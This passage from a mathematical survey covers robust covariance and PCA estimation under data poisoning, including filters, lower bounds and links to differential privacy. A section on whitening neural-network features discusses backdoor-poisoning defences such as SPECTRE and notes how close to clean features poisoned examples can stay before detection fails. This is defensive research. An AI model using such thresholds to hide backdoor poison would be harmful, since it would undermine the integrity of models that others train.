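The idea is simplest for a mean. Suppose that poisoned points make up a fraction ε of the data and move the average by δ along some direction. They must then lie, on average, about δ/ε from the centre along that direction, so they add at least about δ²/ε to the variance there. With 1% poison, a shift of 0.5 requires points about 50 away, which add 25 to the variance. An analyst who knows the clean variance can detect an excess of this size, and the leading eigenvector of the covariance indicates the direction of the attack.

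The covariance of centred data is itself a mean, the average of the matrices xxᵀ, so the same argument applies to it with every power doubled. If a poisoned fraction ε raises the variance along a direction from 1 to 1 + δ, the average squared position of the poisoned points along that direction is about δ/ε. Their average fourth power is then at least about δ²/ε², so they add at least about δ²/ε to the fourth moment. For Gaussian data, whose fourth moment is 3, an adversary who uses 1% poison to raise the variance from 1 to 1.5 therefore raises the fourth moment to at least about 28.

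Poison can also create false correlations, so the algorithm has to examine more than the variance along single directions. Let C be the current estimate and y = C^(−1/2)x the whitened point, that is, the point after a linear transformation that gives the data variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. For any symmetric matrix M whose squared entries add up to 1, define the score

$$q_M(x)=\frac{y^\top M y-\operatorname{tr}M}{\sqrt2}.$$

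If M has a single 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the score is (y₁² − 1)/√2, which tests the variance of the first coordinate. If M instead has 1/√2 in the two entries that link the first and second coordinates, the score is y₁y₂, which tests their correlation. For Gaussian data with covariance C, every score has mean 0 and variance 1.

### The filter step by step

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues takes the poisoned data and ε, and repeats these steps:

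1. Compute the matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over the remaining points. Discard any point whose squared Mahalanobis distance under C exceeds a constant times p log n, since clean points practically never lie that far out.
2. Whiten the points and form yyᵀ − I for each one, which gives p² numbers per point.
3. Find the M whose scores have the largest variance. It is the leading eigenvector of a p² × p² matrix of fourth moments.
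4. If this variance is at most 1 + Kε log²(1/ε), for a constant K, stop and return C.
5. Otherwise, find a distance T from the median score beyond which there are at least three times as many points as clean data could supply. Remove those points and return to step 1.

The data must be centred on zero, if necessary by taking differences between disjoint pairs of points.

In the running example with 1% poison, ordinary PCA flips once the poison is at distance 17.2 along the second axis. At that distance, the largest score variance is 28 instead of 1, and the poisoned points' scores are about 53 from the median. The algorithm's cutoff T must be at least 10 log(1/ε), which is 46 here, so one pass removes all the poison and no clean points.

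With 10% poison at distance 5.2, the largest score variance is 2.5 and the poisoned points score about 5 from the median. Almost no clean point scores that far from the median, but the published cutoff of 23 would not remove the poison. The constants come from a proof for sufficiently small ε, and an analyst who uses the method has to choose lower ones.

The filter has to remove more poisoned points than clean ones. It cannot remove only poison when some poisoned points look ordinary. In step 5, at most about a third of the points beyond the cutoff are clean, so each pass leaves the data closer to the clean sample. The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane traces the idea to a 2009 method for learning linear classifiers that deleted points far out along the leading eigenvector. That method removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

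Filters can also remove points without a cutoff. Diakonikolas and Kane describe filters that give each point a suspicion value f(x), chosen so that the poisoned points account for at least half the total. The squared deviation along the suspicious direction works if the analyst sets it to zero for all but the εn most extreme points. Removing each point with probability proportional to f then removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones on average, and with probability at least 2/3 the process never loses too many clean points. The analyst can instead reduce each point's weight in proportion to f, which makes the guarantee deterministic. Reweighting may need as many as εn rounds, but random removal usually finished within a few rounds on real data sets.

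### Why stopping certifies accuracy

When the algorithm stops, some poison may remain, but it can no longer affect the estimate much. The proof requires the clean data to be stable, meaning that deleting any small fraction of the points cannot change their low moments much. A set of n vectors that should have mean μ and variance 1 in every direction is (ε, δ)-stable if, after any εn of them are deleted, the rest have mean within δ of μ and variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. The covariance filter requires this of the vectors formed from the p² entries of (yyᵀ − I)/√2, with δ of order ε log(1/ε).

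Gaussian data cannot be much more stable than that. If an adversary deletes the outermost 1% of the points along one axis, the variance of the remaining points along that axis falls by 7.5%, which lowers the mean score by 0.053. The variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.71. Both conditions therefore require δ to be at least about 0.054, slightly more than ε log(1/ε), which is 0.046 for ε = 0.01.

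Given stability, the argument takes one inequality. When the algorithm stops, no score has a variance above 1 + Kε log²(1/ε). The surviving clean points already supply at least 1 − O(ε log²(1/ε)) of it, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The poison can therefore supply at most O(ε log²(1/ε)). Let E be the set of poisoned points still present, and let avg denote an average over E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their effect on the mean score is at most

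$$\varepsilon\,\big|\operatorname{avg}_E q_M\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\operatorname{avg}_E q_M^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{O\big(\varepsilon\log^2(1/\varepsilon)\big)}\ =\ O\big(\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

This holds for every M at once, so it limits the error in all variances and correlations together. The full proof must also account for whitening with C instead of the unknown Σ. This weakens the bound only slightly, because deleting a few clean points cannot make C much smaller than Σ in any direction.

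If the algorithm does not stop, a suitable cutoff T must exist. Without one, scores beyond 10 log(1/ε) would be so rare that the poison could add only O(ε log²(1/ε)) to the variance, and the algorithm would have stopped.

The constant K determines how much damage can go undetected. Suppose K = 1 and the adversary places 1% poison at ±3.28 along one axis, drawing the poisoned points' other coordinates from the clean distribution. The variance along that axis rises by 9.7%, and the algorithm still stops immediately. The increase is the same at p = 2 and p = 1,000, so the adversary gains nothing from additional dimensions.

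### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The theorem measures error in the relative Frobenius norm, ‖Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F. In the running example, overestimating the second variance as 1.4 gives a relative error of 0.4, while overestimating the first as 4.4 gives 0.1, although both estimates are off by 0.4. The relative error stays the same under a linear change of coordinates, and a small value implies that the estimated and true Gaussians are close in total variation distance.

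For Gaussian data under the replacement adversary, the filter's relative Frobenius error is O(ε log(1/ε)) with high probability. The first analysis required p³/ε² samples, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced this to order p²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. At p = 100 and ε = 1%, that is 100 million samples before constants, mostly because the error is measured in the Frobenius norm.

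The algorithm can avoid building the p² × p² matrix, which at p = 100 has 100 million entries and would take about 10¹⁴ multiplications to fill in from a million points. It needs only the leading eigenvector, which it can find by repeatedly multiplying a trial M by the matrix. Each of these steps scores every point with M and averages the matrices yyᵀ with the scores as weights, which takes around 10¹⁰ operations.

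Researchers have since developed much faster algorithms of this family for estimating means. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) lists versions based on convex programming, filtering and gradient descent, and others with nearly optimal running time, sample size or memory. All of them require only that the clean points be stable. An analyst can use them to estimate covariance by treating each xxᵀ as a vector with p² entries, provided that the covariance of those vectors is known or bounded.

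Lai and colleagues also estimate the mean of xxᵀ, but they repeatedly halve the dimension instead of filtering. After their algorithm discards or shrinks distant points, the total variance is limited, so the poison cannot have inflated the variance in every direction. The ordinary mean is accurate in the half of the directions with the smallest variance. The algorithm keeps the mean for those directions and repeats the process on the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For p = 100, xxᵀ has 10,000 entries, which takes about 13 halvings.

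The resulting Frobenius error is of order √(ε log p)·‖Σ‖. Ignoring constants, at p = 100 and ε = 1% this is 0.21‖Σ‖, compared with a relative error of 0.046 for the filter. The bound is also less informative in directions of small variance. If the largest variance is 1 and another is 0.01, an error of 0.21 could be much larger than the smaller variance. But the clean data need not be Gaussian. They need only be a linear transformation of variables of which any four are independent, with suitably bounded fourth moments for both the data and the products xxᵀ.

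### Why the filter must know the fourth moments

Step 4 compares the largest score variance with 1, which is the right value for Gaussian data but wrong for other data. A one-dimensional Laplace distribution with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 6, so its clean scores have a variance of 2.5, and a filter designed for Gaussian data would treat its ordinary tails as poison. Uniform data have a fourth moment of only 1.8, so their clean scores vary less than the filter assumes, and poison can add more variance without being detected. With K = 1 and 1% poison, the adversary could raise the variance of uniform data by 16% instead of 9.7% before the filter reacted.

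Even for Gaussian data, the fourth moments depend on the unknown Σ. Diakonikolas and Kane handle this by starting with an upper bound on Σ and improving it. Twice the sample covariance works as the first bound, since poison can inflate the sample covariance enormously but cannot shrink it much. Any upper bound Σ₀ on Σ also gives an upper bound on the variance of xxᵀ, so a robust mean algorithm can estimate Σ with error of order √ε·Σ₀. Each estimate gives a tighter bound for the next round. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, each round cuts the excess tenfold, so a variance estimate that poison has inflated a millionfold comes close to the true value after about seven rounds.

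This first phase reaches a relative error of order √ε for any distribution whose fourth moments are suitably bounded in terms of its covariance. The second phase uses the rapidly decaying tails of Gaussian data to reduce the error over repeated rounds. Each round takes an error of δ to one of order √(εδ) + ε log(1/ε), so the error settles at order ε log(1/ε).

### Elliptical data

For years the nearly optimal filter was limited to Gaussian data because it relied on an exact link between second and fourth moments. *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (Novikov, 2025) extends the filter's error rate to every elliptical distribution, even those with no finite mean. The method projects each point onto a sphere, as spherical PCA does. This removes the points' lengths, so one can treat the projected points as projected Gaussian points.

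In the running example, the projection changes the ratio of the variances from 4 to 2. This distortion shrinks as the effective rank r grows, because Gaussian points then have nearly equal lengths. Novikov proves that the relative error in operator norm is at most of order 1/r. With the 98 additional measurements of variance 1, the running example has r = 25.75, and the ratio of the projected variances is about 3.8.

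The estimate then improves in three stages, each on fresh points:

1. A general algorithm estimates the covariance of the projected points with relative error of order √ε + 1/r. It uses a sum-of-squares relaxation, which replaces a hard search over directions by an easier search over a larger set. Whitening with this estimate makes all the variances nearly equal.
2. A filter tests the variance along single directions only, again through a relaxation. Along single directions, the fourth moments of the projected points are close to the Gaussian ones. The error in operator norm falls to order ε log(1/ε).
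3. After another whitening, the scatter matrix is close enough to the identity for the analyst to use the fourth moments of uniformly random directions. A filter over all M, like the Gaussian one, then achieves an error of order ε log(1/ε) in the Frobenius norm.

The second stage is necessary because small discrepancies in many coordinates can add up for a general M. After the first stage, the unknown fourth moments may differ from the assumed ones by as much as √ε for such M, which is too much to achieve an error of order ε log(1/ε).

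The theorem requires an effective rank of at least a constant times log p, about p²/ε² points up to logarithmic factors, and a poisoned fraction ε that is not too small. For the operator norm, ε must be at least a constant times (log p)/p, and for the Frobenius norm at least a constant times (log p)/√p. If that constant were 1, the Frobenius condition would require ε to be at least 46% at p = 100 and 9% at p = 10,000, so the Frobenius result is useful only in very high dimensions. These limits exist because the distortion from the projection exceeds the theorem's error bound when ε is smaller, not because less poison does more damage.

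The method recovers the scatter matrix up to scale. Getting the covariance also requires estimating the average squared length of the points, a one-dimensional problem that requires some control of the tails. Novikov shows that for elliptical data with tails like those of the Laplace distribution, the operator-norm error is still of order ε log(1/ε). In one dimension, such tails would add another logarithmic factor to the error. In high dimensions, the length of a point averages over many coordinates, so heavy tails in a single direction can come only from variation in the length, which must then have lighter tails than the data.

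### A barrier for efficient algorithms

Matrix depth achieves an error of order ε for Gaussian data, while the filter's error carries an extra factor of log(1/ε). The best evidence that efficient algorithms need this factor comes from the statistical-query model. An algorithm in this model can access the data only by requesting the average of any bounded function over the distribution, and each answer may be off by a small error. Filters fit this model because they use only averages and the share of points beyond a cutoff.

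An adversary can poison data while keeping its low moments equal to those of a standard Gaussian. Suppose the clean data have variance 0.956 along one unknown direction and variance 1 in all the others. The adversary mixes in 1% poison at ±2.31 along the unknown direction, with ordinary values elsewhere. The second moment along that direction becomes 0.947 + 0.053 = 1, and the fourth becomes 2.716 + 0.284 = 3. All moments up to the fifth now equal those of a standard Gaussian. Even with unlimited data and K = 0, the covariance filter detects no poison and returns the identity, which overestimates the variance along that direction by 4.6%.

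The data are detectably non-Gaussian along the hidden direction, but an algorithm that doesn't know this direction has to examine sixth or higher moments, whose number grows at least as fast as p⁶, or search among exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Testing one of these directions reveals almost nothing about the others. As ε shrinks, an adversary who can replace samples can match more and more Gaussian moments while hiding an error larger than any fixed multiple of ε.

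Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart turned this idea into a lower bound in 2017. Novikov concludes from their result that polynomial-time algorithms probably cannot improve on ε log(1/ε) by any fixed power of the logarithm, even in operator norm. Against a replacement adversary, the corresponding barrier for the mean is ε√(log(1/ε)). This barrier depends on the adversary being able to delete points, because Diakonikolas and Kane report an efficient algorithm that estimates the mean with error of order ε when the adversary can only add points.

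These results rule out one family of methods but leave open whether other efficient algorithms could do better. Some algorithms use individual data points in ways that averages cannot imitate. The standard example is solving a system of exact linear equations by elimination. However, most known techniques for noisy data belong to the family, and nobody has found an efficient estimator that beats the bound. At realistic poison levels the logarithm is small, so the barrier adds little error.

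### Principal components without an eigenvalue gap

Any bound on how far a principal component turns must depend on the eigenvalue gap. Novikov uses his covariance estimate to obtain a bound of order ε log(1/ε)/γ for the first component, where γ is the gap between the first two eigenvalues divided by the first. Many uses of PCA need only a direction along which the clean data have close to the largest possible variance. In the earlier example with variances of 1.01 and 1.00, moving one point could turn the first component by 90°, but the variance along the new direction is still 99% of the largest.

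A covariance estimate with small relative operator-norm error η gives a direction of near-maximal variance without assuming an eigenvalue gap. Let û be the estimate's leading eigenvector and λ₁ the largest true variance. The estimated variance along the true leading direction is at least (1 − η)λ₁, and the estimated variance along û is at least as large because û maximizes it. The true variance along û is therefore at least λ₁(1 − η)/(1 + η). For several components, Lai and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which the Frobenius error of their rank-k estimate of Σ exceeds that of the best rank-k matrix by at most O(√(ε log p))·‖Σ‖.

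An algorithm can also estimate the leading principal component without estimating the whole covariance. It takes the leading eigenvector u of the current second-moment matrix and computes the variance along u twice, once from all remaining points and once after dropping the εn most extreme. For clean data with Gaussian-like tails, the two variances differ by a fraction of order ε log(1/ε). If they differ by more, poisoned points are responsible, and the algorithm removes extreme points along u as before. Otherwise, it returns u.

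An adversary can create false directions of large variance but cannot hide a true one, because deleting a few clean points removes only a small part of the clean data's variance. The variance of the remaining data is therefore at least (1 − O(ε log(1/ε)))λ₁ along the true leading direction, and at least as large along u. Since the two computations agree, nearly all of the variance along u is genuine, which gives the guarantee. This procedure uses only second moments, so a sample of order p/ε² suffices. At p = 100 and ε = 1%, that is a million points instead of 100 million.

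When there is a clear gap, the weaker goal bounds the angle less tightly. In the running example, a direction that captures all but 4.6% of the largest variance may lie 14° from the first axis, whereas an operator-norm error of 4.6% of ‖Σ‖ limits the angle to 7° by the Davis–Kahan theorem.

If the leading component involves only k of the p measurements, the sample can be far smaller. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, treat Gaussian data with covariance I + ρvvᵀ, where the unit vector v has at most k nonzero entries. Their filter averages xxᵀ − I over the sample and examines only the k² largest entries of the result. If poisoned points produced those entries, the filter removes points; otherwise, the entries reveal which measurements v involves. The error, of order ε log(1/ε)/ρ, still depends on the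 gap ρ. The required sample size grows as k⁴ and only logarithmically with p. An earlier method needs fewer points but solves slow convex programs, whereas this filter only computes eigenvectors.

### Whitening learned features

The spectral-signatures defence assumes that poison creates the leading principal direction of a neural network's features, which are its internal representations of the training examples. SPECTRE, a 2021 defence, drops this assumption by first whitening the features with a robust estimate of their clean covariance. Its developers reported that it removed backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's output, in cases where earlier defences could not find the poisoned examples.

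The running example shows why the whitening has to be robust. Suppose the two coordinates are features and 5% of the examples are poisoned, all at (0, 4). The variance is 3.8 along the first axis and 1.71 along the second. Spectral signatures therefore use the first axis, where the poisoned examples are in the middle and look the least suspicious. Whitening with the ordinary covariance does not help, because it makes the variance 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out. Whitening with the true clean variances, 4 and 1, gives variances of 0.95 and 1.71. The second axis now has the larger variance, and only about one clean example in 5,000 lies as far out along it as the poison.

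How well this works depends on how far the poisoned features are from the clean ones. A shift of d standard deviations in a fraction ε of the examples adds about εd² to the variance in its direction. A robust covariance estimate has an error of order ε log(1/ε), so the shift stands out only if d² exceeds about log(1/ε). At 5% poison, the threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations, ignoring constants. An attacker whose examples stay closer to the clean ones leaves no reliable signal. Bahng and Zhang's objection to spectral signatures also applies here, because the network that supplies the features was trained on the poisoned data.

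The theorems also do not transfer directly to neural networks. Features need not be Gaussian, and a class with several natural subgroups may have fourth moments that a filter wrongly flags as poison. The samples are also too small. The theory needs on the order of p²/ε² points, but a class of 5,000 images with 512 features each has far fewer than even p² = 262,144. Projecting the features onto their leading 20 principal components first lowers p²/ε² to 160,000 at 5% poison, still 32 times the number of images. The projection also brings back part of the original problem, because poison along a direction of low variance, as in the example, may disappear before the whitening.

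## Covariance estimators built for differential privacy

The filters of the previous section bound the error of an estimate and leave its shift open. Researchers who study privacy have had to bound the shift itself. Differential privacy is a property of randomized algorithms that publish results computed from personal records. It limits what anyone can learn about one person from the output, whatever they already know about everybody else. Let X and X′ be data sets that differ in one record. An algorithm M is (τ, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

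$$P\big(M(X)\in S\big)\le e^{\tau}\,P\big(M(X')\in S\big)+\delta .$$

The privacy budget τ, which most papers call ε, is unrelated to the poisoned fraction. With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. A small δ, such as one in a million, allows for rare outcomes that break this rule. The US Census Bureau uses differential privacy to meet its legal duty to protect privacy, as Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) note in *Privacy Induces Robustness*.

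The simplest way to make an estimate private is to add Gaussian noise to each entry. If one replaced record can shift the estimate by at most Δ in Frobenius norm, whatever the data, then noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\tau}$$

is enough. For τ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.8Δ. The sample covariance has no finite Δ, because one distant record can move it by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise is enough.

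An error bound does not determine the sensitivity Δ either. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Robustness theorems assume that the clean data come from some distribution, but privacy has to hold for every data set. Privacy also has to hide the replacement of one ordinary record by another.

If replacing one record in any data set moves the estimate by at most Δ, then an adversary who replaces m records can move it by at most mΔ, since the records can be replaced one at a time. This is a Lipschitz bound in the poisoned fraction m/n, with L = nΔ. Conversely, a Lipschitz bound over all data sets gives Δ = L/n.

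### Private principal components from bounded transformations

Clipping provides such a bound. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* takes the difference of every pair of points, divides it by √2, clips it to length r or projects it onto a sphere of radius r, and averages the resulting outer products. Taking differences cancels the centre, so the analyst doesn't have to use part of the privacy budget to estimate it. Replacing one record alters a fraction 2/n of the pairs and changes each of their product matrices by at most 2r² in Frobenius norm, so Δ is at most 4r²/n. The method adds noise scaled to this bound to the averaged matrix, then takes the eigenvectors of the result. The eigenvectors are also private, because further computation on a private output can't weaken its guarantee.

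In the running example with n = 1,000, r = 1, τ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the privacy noise turns the first component by about 2.4° (one standard deviation). The sampling error of spherical PCA with a known centre is about 1.8°. At n = 10,000 these fall to 0.24° and 0.6°, because the effect of the noise shrinks as 1/n and the sampling error as 1/√n.

Estimation is much harder in high dimensions. With the 98 further measurements of variance 1 included, the noise matrix at n = 1,000 has an operator norm of about 0.27, ten times the eigenvalue gap of 0.027 that remains after projection. The analyst would need well over 10,000 records to distinguish the first component from the noise.

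The matrix also has compressed eigenvalues, which matters to anyone who uses it as a covariance. In *Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation*, Ramsay (2026) clips data to ellipsoids shaped by the covariance. The theory assumes a known covariance, and Ramsay suggests the private PCA paper as a source for it in practice. An analyst who does this would first have to restore the variances along the private directions.

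### Testing the data first

A fixed clipping radius suits data of roughly known scale. If one variable has variance 1 and another has variance one million, noise large enough to protect the second hides the first. Noise proportional to the data's spread in each direction would solve this, but only if changing one record hardly changes the estimated spread. No accurate estimator has this property on every data set. Brown, Hopkins and Smith (2023), in *Fast, Sample-Efficient, Affine-Invariant Private Mean and Covariance Estimation for Subgaussian Distributions*, build an estimator that has it on well-behaved data sets, and they test privately whether a given data set is well-behaved.

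A subset of the points is λ-good if no member has a squared Mahalanobis distance above λ under the subset's own covariance. Each λ has a unique largest λ-good subset, which a greedy algorithm finds. Using only that subset would be unstable, because replacing one record can turn several other points into slight outliers and remove them too. The estimator therefore finds the largest good subsets for an increasing series of thresholds, starting at λ₀ of order p, and weights each point by the share of these subsets that contain it.

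Suppose X and X′ differ in one record, and k is the number of thresholds in the average. Apart from that record, every good subset of X lies inside the good subset of X′ for the next threshold, and vice versa. So any other point can gain or lose membership in at most one of the k subsets, which changes its weight by at most 1/(kn). On well-behaved data, only about k points are close enough to the thresholds to do so, so the weights change by a constant times 1/n in total. Changing the weight of a point with squared Mahalanobis distance λ by η changes the relative covariance by ηλ. The relative shift is therefore of order p/n.

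The test uses a score close to the number of records one would have to replace to make the whole data set good. Replacing one record changes the score by at most 2, so the algorithm can compare the score with a cutoff using a private, randomized comparison. If the score reaches k, the algorithm returns nothing. If both X and X′ score below k, the ratio of their estimated variances in any direction is between 1 − γ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ = 16e²λ₀/n.

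Applying this step to one record at a time gives a Lipschitz bound for poisoned data. The proof allows k up to n/(4e²λ₀), and replacing m records raises the score of a good data set to at most 2m, so the bound covers poisoned fractions ε up to 1/(8e²λ₀). Within that limit, in large samples, the logarithm of the variance in any direction shifts by at most about Lε, where L = 16e²λ₀. Gaussian points in ten dimensions almost never exceed λ₀ = 60. At that value, L is about 7,100 and the guarantee holds only up to ε = 0.03%. These constants come from a proof and are surely pessimistic.

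When the goal is privacy, k is much smaller, and an adversary can exploit this. With τ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₀ = 60, the published private mean estimator uses k = 98 and requires about 1.4 million records. An adversary who makes 98 of those records (0.007%) extreme can force it to return nothing every time.

To publish a covariance, Brown and colleagues draw N vectors from a Gaussian with the stable covariance and average their outer products. The noise is then larger in directions where the data vary more. About p√N records suffice to hide one person's effect on the N vectors. Accuracy in relative operator norm requires N of order p, and accuracy in Frobenius norm requires N of order p², so the number of records is of order p^(3/2) and p², respectively.

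### A fast estimator for small amounts of poison

A similar kind of pruning also gives a fast robust estimator, one that makes no claim to privacy. Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, aim at a covariance with a relative operator-norm error of at most 1/2, from barely more than p points. Earlier polynomial-time methods took a number of points of order εp², which is 100,000 at p = 10,000 and ε = 0.1%. The data must have mean zero. The algorithm fixes two halves of the data set and then repeats these steps:

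1. Delete every point whose squared Mahalanobis distance, under the covariance of either half, exceeds a limit of order p.
2. Whiten the points of each half with the covariance of the other half. Find pairs within a half whose inner product exceeds a limit t in absolute value, and mark both points of each pair as suspects.
3. Compute the largest share of the variance in any direction that the suspects supply. If it is small, stop and return the covariance of the remaining points.
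4. Otherwise take the direction in which that share is largest. Delete each suspect with a probability proportional to its squared position along this direction, so that the most extreme suspect always goes.

Inner products between pairs of points can reveal poison that the distances of individual points do not. In the earlier example, each point has 100 measurements of variance 1, and 1% of the points are poison placed at distance 10 along one axis, which is as far out as a typical clean point. With 10,000 points, two poisoned points have an inner product of about 50 after whitening. Two clean points typically have one of about 10, and only a few dozen of the 25 million clean pairs reach 50.

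In general, poisoned points that change the variance along some direction by a constant factor must lie at a distance of about 1/√ε along it. Inner products between these points are therefore of order 1/ε, while those between clean points are of order √p. The method works as long as 1/ε is clearly larger than √p.

An adversary with enough points cannot mask the large inner products by giving its points opposing values in the other directions. The sum of m vectors has a squared length of at least zero, so if each vector has a squared length of at most R², their pairwise inner products average at least −R²/(m − 1). For example, 50 vectors of length 10 can lower their average inner product by only about 2.

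The guarantee applies to clean data that satisfy three conditions:

- Every point has a bounded Mahalanobis distance under the covariance of each half.
- Apart from a few exceptions, all pairs within a half have bounded inner products under the covariance of the other half.
- No small set of points supplies more than a share a of the variance in any direction.

For data with tails as light as a Gaussian's, these conditions hold with high probability when the bound on squared distance is of order p and the bound on inner products is of order √p, up to logarithmic factors. If Σ_X is the covariance of the clean sample, the output then lies between (1 − a)Σ_X and [(1 + a)/(1 − 8εt)]Σ_X in every direction. The analyst uses the other constants to set the probability that this fails.

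The proof tracks the number of clean points deleted so far plus the number of poisoned points still present. This count starts at εn or less, and step 1 never deletes a clean point while it is small. If the suspects contribute little variance in every direction, so do the remaining poisoned points, and the output is accurate. Otherwise, the third condition implies that clean suspects contribute only a small part of that variance, so step 4 deletes more poisoned points than clean ones on average. The count therefore tends to fall, and the probability that it ever exceeds Cεn is at most 1/C. The expected number of rounds is at most 2εn.

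For light-tailed data, the method tolerates a poisoned fraction of about 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the limit is 10% at p = 100 and 1% at p = 10,000. Above the limit, the estimator fails completely. If the data have only k bounded moments, with k at least 4, the limit drops to about p^(−1/2−1/k), or 0.1% at p = 10,000 and k = 4, and the analyst must first discard distant points. The running time is of order (n + p)^(ω+1/2), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best known value of ω is below 2.38, so doubling n and p makes the algorithm take about seven times as long. A competing method based on sum-of-squares relaxations uses a similar number of points but has a much larger polynomial running time.

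On light-tailed clean data the algorithm deletes nothing and returns the sample covariance, so its accuracy theorem also bounds the shift. The relative shift is at most a constant times

$$\log n\,\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt p+\sqrt{p/n}\Big).$$

This is not a Lipschitz bound, because the second term remains as ε goes to zero. With p = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that term is 0.01 before the logarithm, even if the adversary replaces only one record. The ε term is larger once ε exceeds 1/√n, which is 0.1% here. Above that, the bound grows in proportion to the poisoned fraction, with a constant of order √p log n.

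The private PCA method's Lipschitz bound holds for every data set and every poisoned fraction, but the method recovers only the principal directions, and only for elliptical data. Duchi and colleagues recover the whole covariance without assuming elliptical symmetry, but only for well-behaved data and with some probability of failure. Making their estimator private would require at least a private test of the data, as in the work of Brown and colleagues, and a bound on the effect of one record.

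### From robust to private, and back

Robust estimators can nevertheless be made private without any such bound. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, score each candidate answer by the smallest number of records one would have to replace before the robust estimator returned that answer, or one within a set tolerance of it. Their algorithm then draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(−τ·score). Replacing one record changes every score by at most 1, so it changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by at most a factor of e^τ. The draw is therefore private with budget 2τ.

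For the median, the score of a value is roughly the number of data points between it and the median. With 10,000 standard Gaussian points and τ = 1, the draw usually lands within a few data points of the median, so the privacy noise is far smaller than the sampling error. All values beyond the outermost data points have the same score, about half the number of data points. Their total weight would be infinite on an infinite line, so the analyst has to choose a range in advance. The range can be enormous, but every estimator that has a breakdown point needs some limit.

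An analyst who accepts a positive δ can get privacy without specifying a range if the robust estimator has one more property. The estimator may decline to answer on some data sets, but when it answers, poisoning up to some fraction ε₀ of the data must either make it decline or shift its answer by at most a fixed amount.

Many parameters make the draw less accurate, because there are far more candidates far from the truth than near it. Multiplying the radius by c multiplies the volume by c^D for D parameters, and the weights have to fall faster than that. This happens once τεn exceeds a multiple of D, where ε is now the poisoned fraction at which the robust estimator reaches the desired error. A Gaussian covariance has about p²/2 parameters, and an error of α in total variation corresponds to a poisoned fraction of about α. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of records for learning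 a Gaussian is

$$n\approx\frac{p^2}{\alpha^2}+\frac{p^2}{\alpha\tau}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}.$$

At p = 100, α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the first term of the sample size, which applies even without privacy, is a million, and privacy adds about 100,000. The general construction takes exponential time. For Gaussian data, Hopkins and colleagues use sum-of-squares relaxations to reach this sample size in polynomial time, and their estimator also tolerates a poisoned fraction of nearly α.

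*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently found the same conversion and showed that the best private and robust errors essentially match for problems with few parameters. A private estimator with privacy budget τ does about as well as a robust one facing an adversary who controls a fraction 1/(τn) of the records.

Georgiev and Hopkins prove the converse, that a private algorithm is also robust to poisoning if it fails rarely enough. Suppose a private algorithm with δ = 0 gives a bad answer on clean data with probability β. Replacing εn records multiplies that probability by at most e^(τεn), so the algorithm stays accurate on poisoned data as long as βe^(τεn) is small. With n = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and 1% poison, the factor is about 22,000, so a failure rate of one in a million could rise to about 2%. With τ = 1 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and β would have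 to be below 10⁻⁴³. The result therefore covers only algorithms that fail extremely rarely, and if δ is positive it has to be just as small. Known limits on robust methods also apply to these private algorithms. For example, order p records are enough to test without privacy whether a Gaussian has identity covariance, but a private test with such a small failure rate requires order p².

### The least shift an accurate estimator can have

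Estimators that use the data well cannot have an arbitrarily small shift. Iverson and colleagues consider p-dimensional Gaussian data with unknown mean and known covariance I, and any estimator of the mean whose expected squared error is at most a constant times p/n, the best possible rate. The shift that a replacement adversary can cause, as a root mean square over clean samples, is then at least of order

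$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon p/n}$$

at some value of the mean.

The term ε arises because an accurate estimator must track the true mean. If the adversary adds a small constant c to εn randomly chosen points, and εn is at most of order √n, the poisoned sample is statistically almost indistinguishable from one in which every point has moved by εc. An accurate estimator must follow that shift, so it also moves by about εc on the poisoned sample. For larger ε, two Gaussians with means ε apart can produce samples that differ in fewer than εn points. The adversary can then turn one sample into the other, and an accurate estimator must give answers about ε apart on average.

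The second term comes from the estimator's variability. An estimator that is accurate for every mean must have an output variance of at least order p/n for some mean. If the sample is split into 1/ε blocks of εn points, the Efron–Stein inequality bounds the output variance by half the sum, over the blocks, of the expected squared change in the output when fresh clean data replace that block. Let S² be the mean square of the largest shift in the output that replacing εn points can cause. Then p/n ≤ S²/(2ε) up to a constant, so S is at least of order √(εp/n).

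With p = 100 and n = 10,000, the two terms are equal at 1% poison, and the second is larger below that. When a single record is replaced, the second term equals √p/n, so a rate-optimal mean estimator must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √p on typical data. An estimator by Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie matches the lower bound up to logarithms but takes too long to compute. Their efficient version has a shift of order ε + √(ε√(p/n)), which is about twice as large at 1% poison in this example. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can do better.

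This theorem appears to have no published counterpart for covariance matrices. Iverson and colleagues prove their results for Gaussian means and for the success probability of a yes-or-no variable. The lower bound of Ozminkowski and colleagues applies to covariances, but it bounds the error rather than the shift.

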